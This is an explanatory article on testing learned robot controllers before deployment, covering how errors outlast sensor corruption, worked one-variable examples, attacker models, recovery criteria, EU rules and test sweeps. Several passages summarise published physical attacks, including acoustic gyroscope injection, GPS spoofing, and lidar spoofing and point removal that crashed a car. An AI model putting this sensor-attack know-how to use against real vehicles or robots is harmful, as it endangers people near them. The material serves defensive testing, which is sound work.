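# Testing learned controllers before deployment: lasting sensor corruption, recovery and adaptive attacks

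## What happens when a learned controller's sensors are wrong

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a trained neural network that turns sensor readings into continuous commands, such as joint torques or wheel speeds, many times a second. Researchers have trained such networks to move robot arms, to make heavy four-legged robots walk and, in simulation, to keep an F-16 level. Engineers derive a conventional controller from equations they wrote for the machine, whereas a learned one is trained from demonstrations or by trial and error in a simulator. Its weights give little clue to what it will do when a reading is wrong, so testers have to run it to find out.

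Sensor readings can go wrong because dirt settles on a lens, a GPS position drifts, a gyroscope develops a constant offset, or somebody deliberately puts a pattern in a camera's view. All of these count as corruption. Before deployment, a tester wants to know whether the controller fails while the corruption lasts, whether it recovers once the corruption stops, and whether those two answers still hold against an attacker who has adapted to this particular controller. The word "robustness" tends to cover all three, but a controller can do well on one and badly on another. A machine with a single moving quantity is enough to show this, using only simple arithmetic.

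### The control loop

Control engineers call the machine under control, or a simulation of it, the plant. Its true state is its actual physical condition, meaning its positions and speeds. Sensors measure part of that state, and their output is the observation the controller receives. The controller turns the observation into a command, the command moves the plant into its next state, and the cycle repeats. An episode is a run of these cycles from a starting state to a fixed last step, or to an early end such as a fall. Testers score an episode by whether the robot completed its task, or by the return, the sum of the rewards from each step (usually with later rewards counting for less).

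Some controllers don't take in a new observation at every step. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes closed-loop control, where each command depends on the current state, from open-loop control, where it doesn't. Many robot policies combine the two. They produce a chunk of actions from one observation, and the robot executes the whole chunk open-loop. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenVLA-OFT, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the motions of a robot arm. The model's chunks are eight steps long at 20 steps a second, so one bad image determines 0.4 seconds of movement.

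Some controllers also have a memory, meaning internal state that they carry from step to step. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) describes a policy for Kyon, a 68 kg quadruped, that uses a history of the robot's readings of its own body to infer which joints have lost power, although no sensor reports the fault directly. This kind of memory can also keep bad readings after the sensors are working again, which is one possible reason a controller may not recover.

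*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formal model of a control loop with corrupted sensors. An adversary replaces the true state s with a false reading ν(s). The controller chooses its command from ν(s), but the plant moves on from s, because the adversary changes only the reading. The paper's example is a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. The problem would be trivial if the adversary could report anything, so the paper restricts ν(s) to a set B(s) of allowed readings near the true state. In practice, this set is usually defined by one number, the perturbation budget, often written ε, which limits how far each observation may differ from its true value.

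*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) also limits perturbations to ε in the L∞ norm, so no single coordinate changes by more than ε. But these perturbations shift the plant's true state, as a bump in the ground shifts a robot or turbulence shifts a jet. A false sensor reading affects the plant only when the controller acts on it. Results from the two set-ups therefore do not transfer directly, even when ε has the same value in both.

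The taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers partly by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker can read the controller's weights, gradients and internal state, and can therefore compute which false reading would do the most damage. A black-box attacker can only feed in observations and observe the controller's outputs. Zhang and colleagues test against white-box attacks, while Xiong and colleagues treat both the controller and its environment as black boxes and search for harmful shifts by repeated simulation. Surviving a competent white-box attack is normally the stronger result, because the attacker has more information.

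### Why the error outlives the bad reading

When an image classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the error does not affect the next photograph, so counting the wrong answers gives a fair measure of the harm. In a control loop, a wrong answer is a command that changes the state of the plant. The next observation may be accurate, but it describes a state that the plant would not otherwise have reached, and the controller has to continue from there.

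Wu and colleagues tested whether a robot could still finish its task after its camera images were corrupted and then restored. They used LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated manipulation tasks, and corrupted the images with an adversarial patch, a small square of optimised pixels. When the patch stayed for five chunks (two seconds) after it began to affect the commands, the robot went on to finish the task in 36.2% of episodes once the patch was removed. It finished every time in the matched runs without a patch. After the patch was removed, the runs differed in where the arm and the objects were, since the camera images were clean again and the network was the same.

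A wrong command may also put the plant in a state where the controller issues a worse one at the next step. Control theorists call the resulting growth in error compounding error, and it can happen even when the sensors work correctly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this affects controllers that learn only from an expert's demonstrations, with no chance to practise. On some plants, any such controller that is smooth and deterministic makes errors in operation that are exponentially larger, in the length of the task, than its errors on the expert's data. This holds even for plants that damp out disturbances by themselves. The demonstrations can fit two different plants equally well, and feedback that imitates the expert on one destabilises the other. If the plant itself may be unstable, no network or algorithm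 can avoid the problem by learning from demonstrations alone.

In their simulation of one such plant, sending random commands or no commands at all did worse than the learned controllers at first. But the errors from these two baselines did not accumulate, and both eventually did better than every learned policy in the comparison. Chunking actions helped the learned policies considerably. These are worst-case results, and many real controllers work. Still, the size of a command error is a poor guide to its consequences, because feedback can later shrink or amplify the error.

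### A plant with one variable

Take a plant whose state is a single number x, the distance from where it ought to be. The tilt of a balanced pole would do. Each step follows the rule

x' = 1.1x + u,

where x' is the next state and u is the command. Left alone, the plant drifts away from zero by a further 10% each step, so it is unstable. The controller receives the observation x + d, where d is the sensor error, and its command is

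u = −0.6(x + d).

The perturbation budget is 1, so d may take any value from −1 to 1. No training went into this controller, and it has one weight where a real network might have millions, but the loop around it is the same. Putting the two lines together gives

x' = 0.5x − 0.6d.

With clean sensors, d is zero and x halves at every step.

If the sensor now develops a constant offset of d = 1, x moves from zero to −0.6, −0.9, −1.05 and −1.125, and settles at −1.2. There the observation is −0.2, so the observed error is small, and the resulting command of 0.12 keeps the plant in the wrong place because 1.1 × (−1.2) + 0.12 = −1.2. The plant will stay there for as long as the offset lasts.

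Then the offset disappears. After the release, the moment when clean observations return, x moves through −0.6, −0.3, −0.15 and −0.075. If recovery means coming within 0.1 of zero, it takes four steps, and never more however long the offset lasted, because x cannot go below −1.2. If the specification requires x to stay within 1 of zero, this controller fails under corruption from the third bad step on, but always recovers within four steps of the release. Reporting only one of these results would be misleading.

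Now suppose the error d is random, drawn independently at each step and uniformly between −1 and 1, so that the budget is the same as before. Then d has variance 1/3, and the variance v of the state settles where v = 0.25v + 0.36 × 1/3, which gives v = 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A tester who uses this noise will therefore typically see excursions of about 0.4, a third of what the constant offset produces. The state would come near −1.2 only after a run of errors that were all close to +1.

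For this plant, the constant offset is provably the worst case. The next state rises with x and falls with d, so no sequence of errors inside the budget can push x lower than a steady +1 does, or higher than a steady −1 does. Zhang and colleagues similarly define the worst-case value of a fixed controller as its lowest expected return under any allowed adversary. In their three-state example, the ordinary score and the worst-case score rank two policies in opposite orders. The policy that is best with clean readings earns nothing once the adversary swaps the readings, while a policy that acts at random still earns something because the swap does not affect it. With a neural network in the loop, testers cannot find the worst case by inspection and have to search for it with an optimised attack.

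### The same plant with a weak motor

Real motors have limits, so we now cap the command at 0.1 in size. When the formula gives a larger command, the plant receives 0.1 in the same direction. Everything else is unchanged. The system starts again from x = 0, with the offset held at d = 1.

The formula now gives a command of −0.6, but the motor delivers only −0.1. The state drifts slowly away from zero, through −0.1, −0.21, −0.331 and so on. After a few steps this looks much better than the uncapped plant, which had reached −1.05 by its third step. The table gives the state at release for different lengths of exposure, and the number of clean steps the controller then needs to bring x within 0.1 of zero.

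| Steps with d = 1 | x at release | Clean steps to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.210 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.331 | 4 |
| 4 | −0.464 | 6 |
| 5 | −0.611 | 9 |
| 6 | −0.772 | 15 |
| 7 | −0.949 | 31 |
| 8 | −1.074 | never |

After seven bad steps, the full push of 0.1 towards zero is only slightly stronger than the plant's own drift. The first clean step moves x from −0.949 to −0.944, and the return takes 31 steps. After eight bad steps, the drift is stronger. The first clean step moves x from −1.074 to −1.082, and x keeps moving away from zero indefinitely, even though the sensors are now correct and the controller is pushing towards zero at full strength.

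The duration of sensor corruption can therefore have a threshold. Tests on the uncapped plant don't reveal this, because longer corruption there does no further harm after the first few steps. Short exposures on the capped plant give little warning either. Two, three and four steps of corruption lead to recovery times of 2, 4 and 6, and a tester might well assume that the trend stays linear. The worst-case argument for the uncapped plant also applies here, because the next state still rises with x and never rises with d. So eight is the smallest number of bad steps that can put this plant beyond recovery from a start at zero, whatever errors the attacker picks within the budget.

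The length of the observation window after release matters just as much. Ten clean steps after release, the plant that had seven bad steps is at about −0.87 and the one that had eight is at about −1.19. A test that stops there and records only "not yet recovered" can't distinguish them. Thirty steps is still too short, because the recoverable plant is then at −0.105, just outside the tolerance, and comes inside at the next step. A tester who records the whole path of x can see that one plant is recovering and the other is moving further away. This is harder to see right at release, when the two move in opposite directions by only 0.005 and 0.007 per step and a little measurement noise would hide the difference.

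Random errors are more dangerous here than they were without the cap. While the magnitude of x is below about 0.83, the average command under uniform noise is −0.1x, which exactly cancels the plant's growth of 0.1x. On average, then, x moves neither toward zero nor away from it. It wanders in steps of roughly 0.09 and, given enough time, will pass the point beyond which the controller cannot bring it back. But a thirty-step noise test starting from x = 0 would most likely pass, even though a steady offset of the same size destroys the plant in eight steps.

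When the offset never stops, the capped plant does not settle at −1.2 as the uncapped one did, because staying there takes a command of 0.12 and the motor can supply only 0.1. The state stays near −1.2 for a few steps, which might look like an equilibrium on a plot, then drifts away and does not return.

### Input-to-state stability

The uncapped plant has a property that the capped one lacks, which control theory calls input-to-state stability. Eduardo Sontag introduced it in 1989 for systems with an outside input. *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* lists disturbances and estimation errors among the inputs it covers, and a sensor error also fits. A system is input-to-state stable if the distance of its state from zero never exceeds the sum of two amounts. One depends on where the system started and fades with time, and the other depends only on the largest disturbance so far.

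For a system that moves in steps, *Differentially Private Average Consensus* (2015) gives the condition, after Jiang and Wang, in essentially this form:

|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + γ(D),

where x(k) is the state after k steps and D is the largest size that the disturbance reaches. The bound must hold for every starting state and every bounded disturbance, with the same two functions β and γ throughout. The function γ is zero when D is zero and increases with D. The function β increases with the starting distance in the same way, and for any given starting distance it falls to zero as k grows.

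For the uncapped plant both functions are easy to find. Each step halves the old state and adds at most 0.6D, so the total contribution of the sensor error cannot exceed 0.6D × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), which is 1.2D. Hence

|x(k)| ≤ |x(0)|/2^k + 1.2D.

The constant offset comes arbitrarily close to the second term, so 1.2 is the smallest number that works there. Any linear system x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) with a stable A has the property, and in this example A is 0.5.

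The two terms correspond to two of the tester's questions. While the corruption lasts, 1.2D limits how far off the plant can be in the long run. At release, the bound applies again with D = 0 and the current state as the new starting point, so only the halving term remains. If the error at release is 1.2, it is guaranteed to be at most 0.075 after four steps. Sontag reports a theorem that makes this split precise in continuous time. A system is input-to-state stable exactly when its undisturbed version is stable and the size of the input alone sets a limit on how far off the state can be in the long run.

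A system can recover from a displaced state when there is no disturbance, yet diverge under a steady one. Sontag's example is the equation ẋ = −arctan(x) + u, where ẋ is the rate of change of x and u is the disturbance. With u = 0, the state returns to zero from any starting point. But the pull towards zero never exceeds π/2 (about 1.57), so a steady disturbance of 2 makes x grow without limit. This system would still pass a recovery test that starts from a handful of displaced states.

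The capped plant fails the definition more thoroughly. From x = 2, even with perfect sensors, the state moves to 2.1, then 2.21, and keeps growing, and no fading term can bound that growth. The plant behaves better when both the starting state and the sensor errors are small. A constant sensor error below 5/6 never takes the state from zero past −1, however long it lasts, because the command needed to hold the resulting state stays under 0.1. The corruption therefore has a threshold in size as well as in duration, and an offset of 0.8 for an hour does less harm than an offset of 1 for eight steps.

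Input-to-state stability is a weaker assurance than it may sound. Sontag explains that the theory concerns whether suitable functions β and γ exist and, by design, does not specify their values. A robot arm could be input-to-state stable even if its γ allowed a deviation of ten metres for a sensor error of one centimetre. Anyone deciding whether to deploy a controller needs to know these values, and for a plant with a neural network in the loop, they will mostly have to come from tests.

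### The states from which a plant can return

The capped plant's point of no return is |x| = 1, where its outward drift of 0.1|x| per step equals the motor's maximum push of 0.1. Closer in, the motor can bring the plant back, though slowly if it starts near the edge. Further out, the drift exceeds anything the motor can counter. In general, the edge lies at the cap divided by the growth rate. A motor twice as strong would put it at 2, and then even a permanent offset of d = 1 could not drive the plant past the edge, since it would come to rest at −1.2.

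*Null Controllability* (Hu and Lin, 2001) defines the null controllable region as the set of all states that bounded commands can steer back to zero. This region does not depend on the controller. From x = −1.074, neither a better-trained network nor a second set of sensors would help, because the best possible command is already +0.1 at every step. A stronger motor can help, as can an intervention before the eighth bad step.

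This point is old in control engineering and is not specific to learned controllers or one-variable examples. *Saturated feedback stabilizability to trajectories for the Schlögl parabolic equation* (2021) includes a short continuous-time theorem that no controller can stabilise a system from every starting state if the free dynamics are unstable and the control has any finite limit. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture, lists this among the basic facts about unstable plants that engineers should know but too often ignore. Stein's argument extends the one above to more variables. Along the direction in which the plant diverges, a bounded command gives only a bounded push, and far enough out the plant's own motion exceeds that push. The same reasoning covers limits on how fast a command can change. Stein concludes that engineers must check that the worst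 external upsets do not drive the plant out of its region of attraction, the set of states from which it returns under its actual controller.

Stein simulated a prototype controller for the X-29, a research aeroplane with forward-swept wings that was so unstable at some speeds that flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick. The simulation limited how fast the control surfaces could move. Small pilot commands gave ordinary responses. Larger commands drove the surfaces to their speed limit, and beyond that point a slight further increase made the aeroplane diverge. This is the same kind of abrupt change as the one between seven and eight bad steps. Stein also discusses the Saab JAS-39 Gripen, another unstable design, which crashed on landing in February 1989. The official findings were not out when he spoke, but press reports attributed the crash to how the control laws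 behaved when the surfaces hit their speed limits, not to broken hardware.

For the capped plant, the region of attraction and the null controllable region are both all x between −1 and 1, because this controller pushes the right way at full strength whenever x is far from zero. A trained network might not. If its training never took it near x = −0.9, it may push too weakly there, or the wrong way, and fail to return the plant to zero when another controller would have succeeded. Both regions are intervals only because the state is a single number. A robot arm has many joints, and the objects it handles can slip or fall, so nobody can draw either region. Testers sample states instead. They let the corruption move the plant, then give the controller clean observations and wait long enough to see whether the plant recovers.

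## Writing down the corruption, the attacker and the pass criteria

A tester who defines failure after seeing the runs can usually find a definition that the controller passes. For example, after seven bad steps, the capped plant meets a recovery deadline of 31 steps but misses one of 30. So the tester writes a specification before the first run that fixes the failure event, the corruption, the attacker and the terms of recovery.

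### What counts as a failure

The failure event should be something that happens to the plant, such as a fall, a collision, a joint pushed past its limit, or a task left unfinished when the episode ends. Return can hide all of these. Suppose a walking robot's return is normally 100 per episode. If corruption makes it fall at once in one episode out of ten, with zero return in that episode, its mean return is 90. If corruption only slows it by a tenth in every episode, its mean return may also be 90. The specification should list the failure events and require a count of each, with return recorded alongside.

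In some benchmarks, a lower return means an earlier failure. *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) uses CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. The controller gets one point per step, and the episode ends early if the pole tips more than 12° or the cart strays too far, so the return is the number of steps survived. Rewards for real robots tend to include speed, energy use and smoothness too, and then a tester can't work out the number of falls from the return.

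Different failure events also need separate counts. Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026), in *Banshee*, attack drones that follow a person by camera. They play sound at the gimbal, the motorised mount that steadies the camera. They report success in 93.6% of simulated trials, which combines the 75.0% in which the drone switched to following the wrong object and the 18.6% in which it lost its target. An owner worried about theft would want the 75.0% figure on its own.

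In *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out that fooling a component doesn't always harm the vehicle. They describe two ways an attacker could make a car brake hard for no reason. Both start with false returns to the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Faking an obstacle right in front of the car is technically difficult. Faking a moving vehicle further away is more feasible, because the car's prediction software may then predict a collision. A test distinguishes these two attacks if it counts hard braking, but not if it only counts detections of fake objects.

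### Kinds of corruption and how large they get

Most sensor faults fall into seven classes. Each also needs a duration.

| Class | What the controller receives | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The true reading plus a constant | Size and sign |
| Drift | The true reading plus a growing error | Rate and final size |
| Noise | The true reading plus a random error | Spread, and how fast the error varies |
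| Dropout | No reading, or a default such as zero | Which channels, and how often |
| Frozen value | The last good reading, repeated | Which channels |
| Delay | A correct reading from some time ago | Age of the reading |
| Occlusion | An image or scan with part of it covered | Position and area |

The sizes of ordinary faults come from the sensor's data sheet and from logs of the machine in service. The best guide to the size of a deliberate attack is what researchers have achieved on real hardware.

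**Sound on inertial sensors.** The gyroscope in a phone or small robot contains a vibrating mass. Sound near its resonant frequency shakes the mass, so the sensor reports a rotation that isn't happening. In *Injected and Delivered*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018) explain why attackers found this false reading hard to control. The sensor might sample a 20,000 Hz vibration only 200 times a second. Because 20,000 is an exact multiple of 200, every sample falls at the same point in the vibration's cycle, and the false reading is a constant bias. But if the sampling rate drifts by only 0.01 Hz, the samples trace out a false oscillation of 1 Hz, and the bias turns into something like noise.

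Tu and colleagues got round this by playing the tone loudly while the false reading pointed the way they wanted and softly otherwise. A phone lying still half a metre from a 50-watt sound source then recorded 1,008° of rotation in about 25 seconds. The false angular speed averaged 0.70 radians per second and peaked at 4.73. If a controller adds up gyroscope readings to get a heading, that heading would drift by 40° per second. *Siren Song* (2025) describes another attack, which exploits insecure amplifiers to give an accelerometer a constant shifted reading.

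Of the 25 devices that Tu and colleagues tested, sound affected 23 and gave the attackers some directional control over 17. One small balancing robot sped up in the direction of the false rotation. Another stopped working and fell over. Sound had a visible effect from at most 7.8 metres away, and for usable control the attackers had to be within a half or a third of each device's maximum distance. They took 10 to 60 seconds to find the right tone and might have to retune it after several minutes. Corruption lasting a whole episode is therefore realistic for a robot that stays within a few metres of the sound source.

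**Satellite navigation.** A spoofer transmits forged satellite signals so that the receiver computes a false position or time. *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (2017) describes a 2013 experiment in which Bhatti and Humphreys led a yacht onto a track hundreds of metres from its intended one. Zhang, Luo and colleagues give this type of attack their top grade for both continuity and intensity, meaning it works reliably from moment to moment and exceeds typical faults. However, it works only if the vehicle trusts satellite navigation over its other sensors, so a tester should corrupt the raw position and leave the vehicle's own sensor fusion running.

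**Lidar.** Published attack sizes vary widely. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark built on recorded driving data, injects between 100 and 1,000 false points, although it cites equipment that can inject 4,200. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) cites an attack that compromised about 7,000 points, or 99% of those in an 83° sector. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, injected at least 1,000 points into the lidar of a car moving at 60 km/h. A full description of an attack needs more than the number of points. *Navigating Threats* (2024) also covers how well the attacker controls the distance, pattern and shape of the false points, and whether the attack works on a moving target.

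Lasers can also erase real objects from lidar data, which reaches the controller as a dropout or an occlusion. On three commercial lidars, Sato and colleagues removed over 96% of the points in a window 20° wide and 16° high. Earlier road experiments had reached 5 km/h at most. In theirs, the attack began when the car was 110 metres away and succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, its braking distance at 60 km/h. At that speed, the car covers those 90 metres in about 5.4 seconds, which is a reasonable exposure for this kind of attack. They also attacked a car steered by ordinary self-driving software, and it crashed into a mock parked car.

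An attacker can create a delay by replaying old scans. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) gives the example of a car following another at 110 km/h. When the leading car slows, the attacker periodically feeds in scans recorded before it slowed. Each replayed scan is a plausible reading, so a filter that only rejects impossible values would let it through.

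A smaller or slower corruption can do more damage than a larger or faster one. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) simulated a false wall moving towards and away from a vehicle that located itself by matching each lidar scan to earlier ones. The matching ignored points that had moved further than a set limit. With a limit of 1.0 metre, the error was largest when the wall moved at 9.8 metres per second, and with a limit of 0.5 metres, it was largest at 4.9 metres per second. At ten scans a second, a common rate, the wall would move 0.98 or 0.49 metres between scans, just inside the limit in each case. A specification for drift should list several rates, including slow ones.

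### The attacker

"White-box" and "black-box" are too coarse for a specification, because an attacker may know one part of a machine well and another hardly at all. Li and colleagues set out their assumptions in useful detail. Their attacker knows which gimbal the drone uses and has bought an identical one for experiments, but does not know the tracking software and uses substitute trackers instead. The attacker can watch the drone and its target throughout, and has attached a small sound source and a motion sensor to the drone, perhaps while posing as a maintenance technician, but cannot access the camera feed or internal data. Li and colleagues also consider a weaker attacker who never touches the drone. In their physical tests, on a benchtop and in flight, the attacks succeeded 95.5% of the time overall.

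The specification should list what the attacker may alter. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they target the environment, observations, rewards, actions or the policy itself. In a sensor test, the attacker may change only observations, and usually only some of them. For example, an attacker with a loudspeaker can change the gyroscope reading but not the joint angles.

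Besides the size limit ε, an attacker's budget can include the three limits Behzadan and Hsu use: the number of features altered in each observation, the number of observations altered, and the probability of altering any given observation. Two attackers with the same ε can differ greatly if one gets five steps and the other gets five hundred.

The tester also has to choose when the corruption starts. When Behzadan and Hsu let a trained attacker choose when to act on CartPole, it attacked mostly in the first steps of the episode, contrary to an earlier assumption that attacks near the end work best. A test that always starts the corruption at step 100 would have missed these early attacks. *ATLAS* separates the onset of an attack, when a detector that combines several frames still holds clean ones, from the later period when false frames have accumulated. The same distinction applies to any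 controller with memory, so it should be tested with exposures both shorter and longer than its memory.

It makes sense to specify two attackers. The first should be limited to what somebody could realistically do to this machine where it will be used. The second should be white-box, with full knowledge of the controller and its defences, because a real attacker may eventually learn these details. If the controller withstands the first attacker but not the second, the decision to deploy depends partly on how well its owner can keep the weights and design secret.

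### Keeping the task solvable

If the attacker's budget is large enough, no controller can pass, so a failure is not evidence against the controller being tested. For the capped plant, we can calculate exactly where this begins. Suppose the plant starts within 0.05 of zero and the attacker can alter each reading by up to 1. As long as the state is between −1 and 1, the attacker can make every reading zero. A plant that starts at 0.05 and one that starts at −0.05 then look identical, so any controller sends both the same commands. The gap between them grows by 10% a step whatever those commands are, and after 32 steps it is 0.1 × 1.1³², or about 2.11. The region from which the plant can return is 2 wide, so at least one of the two is outside it and cannot recover.

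The task is still solvable when the corruption lasts 31 steps. A controller that ignored its sensors and sent no commands during the corruption would leave the plant at most 0.96 from zero, and could bring it back once clean readings returned. The original controller, starting from zero, fails after eight corrupted steps, so its failure was avoidable from eight steps to 31. From 32 steps onwards, the attacker can defeat every possible controller from at least one of the two starting states.

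Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, treat the same problem in training. They imagine a robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. On open ground, the robot may recover even if an attacker removes nearly all its sensor information. The same attack on the bridge would make crossing virtually impossible, even after unlimited training. A good controller should learn to avoid the bridge if there is another route, but if there isn't, the attack has to be weak enough that the robot can still find a way across.

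Their solution is to limit an attack by how much reward it leaves within reach. Take a state and an action, and let Q be the best return that any policy could obtain from there with no attack. Let Q_min be the best return still obtainable under the worst attack in the budget. An attack is α-reward-preserving if some policy adapted to it can still obtain at least

Q_min + α(Q − Q_min).

If Q is 500, Q_min is 100 and α is 0.6, a return of 340 must remain possible. The permitted perturbation size therefore varies by state and is smaller at places like the bridge.

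Nobody can compute the best possible policy for a realistic robot, so Schott and colleagues substitute a reference policy and train a network to estimate its return at each perturbation size. They tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. With the controller held fixed, lower values of α led to larger perturbations and lower returns, as intended. Controllers trained at a single perturbation size were robust near that size but performed much worse at considerably smaller or larger ones, which is a good reason to test several sizes, including some below the expected maximum. The main comparisons use one simulated task with three training seeds per setting.

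Schott and colleagues proposed the method for training, and using it to set test budgets is an extension. It requires a reference controller with the same sensors and motors, perhaps a copy of the tested controller retrained on the same corruption. If the reference completes the task under the same attack, the tested controller's failure was avoidable. If the reference also fails, the test doesn't show whether the failure was avoidable, because a better controller might exist. The tester should judge success by task completion, since a controller can keep 60% of its return and still fall at the end of the episode.

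### The terms of recovery

A specification for recovery needs a tolerance and a deadline. The tolerance is how close to normal the plant has to come. It should normally be set from clean runs, because a walking robot sways even when nothing is wrong, and no controller could meet a tolerance tighter than that sway. The deadline is measured from the release and should depend on the job. A robot on a wide warehouse floor can take ten seconds to steady itself, but one on a staircase probably can't.

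The plant must also stay within the tolerance for some minimum time. Suppose a robot's body swings 5° to each side every two seconds, and the tolerance is 1°. The body passes through the tolerance band twice in each swing, for about 0.13 seconds each time. Without a minimum time, the tester would record a recovery at the first pass even though the robot never stopped swinging. Requiring the robot to stay in the band for one full swing avoids this.

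A specification that uses words like "resilience" or "robustness" should define them, because papers use them differently and they may not refer to recovery. Behzadan and Hsu define resilience as the smallest number of perturbations an attacker needs to cause the greatest possible loss of return, and robustness as the largest loss an attacker can cause with a limited number of perturbations. Neither definition measures recovery after the attack stops. They attacked controllers trained by two common methods, DQN and A2C, on CartPole, where a perfect score is 500. Destroying nearly all the return took an average of 6.95 perturbations for DQN and 8.71 for A2C, so A2C is more resilient by their definition. Five perturbations reduced DQN's return by 462.5 points and A2C's by 224, so A2C is also more robust. But the episode ends once the pole tips too far, and these figures don't show whether a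 controller that survived the perturbations would have steadied the pole afterwards. Schott and colleagues use "local robustness" for something much closer to recovery.

### What law and standards require

European law requires some manufacturers to deal with corrupted inputs but lets them set the numerical pass criteria. Article 15 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which may include a robot's controller, depending on the product and its use. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, for example through backups and fail-safe plans. The article also requires measures against attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. An amending law moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system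 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. Section 1.1.9 of its Annex III, headed "Protection against corruption", covers only connected devices, hardware that carries signals, and safety-critical software and data, and it requires the machine to collect evidence of interference with them. Sound played at a gyroscope doesn't fit this easily, since it alters the measurement before any data exist. Section 1.2.1 is probably more relevant. Where the risks call for it, control systems must withstand external influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation.

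The international standards series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessment. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which prove properties over a whole range of inputs. One of its criteria, reachability, concerns whether a network that acts over many steps can end up in a failure state, which is close to the problem here.

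None of these texts specifies a perturbation size, an exposure or a recovery deadline for a particular machine, or how much the attacker should know. A manufacturer has to choose these and be ready to justify the choices.

### A specification for a walking robot

The robot below is invented, and its numbers are examples, not recommended limits. The largest gyroscope bias is the average bias that Tu and colleagues induced in a phone. A "cell" is one combination of corruption, size, exposure and attacker.

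| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Robot and task | A 30 kg four-legged robot walks 20 m along a corridor at 0.8 m/s. Episodes last 40 s. |
| Under test | The controller, running at 50 steps a second with 0.5 s of memory, and the gyroscope filter it will use in service |
| Failure events, counted separately | Body touches the floor; robot hits a wall; a joint exceeds its torque limit for over 0.1 s; robot has not covered 20 m by the end |
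| Return | Recorded, with no effect on pass or fail |
| Bias | Pitch gyroscope: ±0.1, ±0.3, ±0.7 rad/s |
| Drift | Heading: 1, 5 and 20° per second, up to 90° |
| Noise | Joint angles: uniform within ±0.02 rad, drawn afresh each step |
| Dropout | Depth camera: 10% or 50% of frames blank |
| Frozen value | One knee sensor repeats its last reading |
| Delay | All readings 20, 60 or 100 ms old |
| Occlusion | Lower quarter or lower half of the depth image covered |
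| Exposure | Starts between 5 and 10 s into the episode; lasts 0.2, 1 or 5 s, or until the end |
| Realistic attacker | Has a loudspeaker within 4 m and an identical robot to practise on; sees the robot move; does not know the weights; alters only the gyroscope, by up to 0.7 rad/s |
| White-box attacker | Reads the weights, gradients, memory and filter; chooses the start time; alters only the gyroscope, by up to 0.7 rad/s |
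| Solvability check | In each cell, a reference controller retrained on that corruption must complete the task in 90 of 100 runs. If it does not, the cell is "undecided". |
| Recovery | Body tilt within 5° and speed within 0.1 m/s of clean walking; reached within 3 s of release and held for 1 s; observation continues for 10 s after release |
| Pass, in every cell not marked undecided | During exposure, the robot falls in under 2% of runs. After release, it recovers in at least 95% of the runs in which it was still standing. |

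## Testing under corruption that does not stop

To find out whether a controller fails while its sensors are wrong, a tester corrupts them early in an episode, leaves them that way until the end, and counts the failures. The result depends on how large the corruption is and how many readings it affects, so the tester varies both, from no corruption to a level at which the controller clearly fails.

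### The sweep

For a baseline, the tester picks, say, 100 starting states, fixes the random seeds, and runs the controller from each state without corruption. The tester then reuses the same states and seeds for every corrupted condition. If the robot falls in 4 clean runs and 10 corrupted ones, the tester can check whether the 10 include the original 4 and compare each new fall with the clean run from the same start. With new starting states, some of the difference might come from harder starts.

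A controller's good result on clean tests is a poor predictor of its results under corruption. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 robot policies on eight manipulation tasks, with 42 kinds of change to the scene, camera, robot or instruction. On the unchanged tasks, the policy FastWAM completed 97.8% and π0.5 93.3%. When the changes occurred during the run, FastWAM fell to 70.1% and π0.5 to 73.8%, so π0.5 now ranked above FastWAM.

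The tester should apply one class of corruption at a time, because an average over several classes can hide a severe weakness in one. FastWAM succeeded 55.9% of the time averaged over all the changes that lasted the whole episode, but only 5.2% of the time when the changes affected its observations, such as a different camera view. Combinations of faults are also worth testing, but only after the separate tests, because otherwise the tester won't know which fault caused a failure.

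Within each class, the sizes run from zero upwards. The run at size zero still uses the code that injects the corruption, and it should reproduce the clean baseline exactly. If it doesn't, the test software is disturbing the controller. The largest size should make the controller fail in most runs, even if no realistic attacker could produce corruption that large. A sweep that stops before that point shows only that the controller's limit is higher. Once a coarse sweep has found the range where failures become more frequent, the tester adds more sizes within it.

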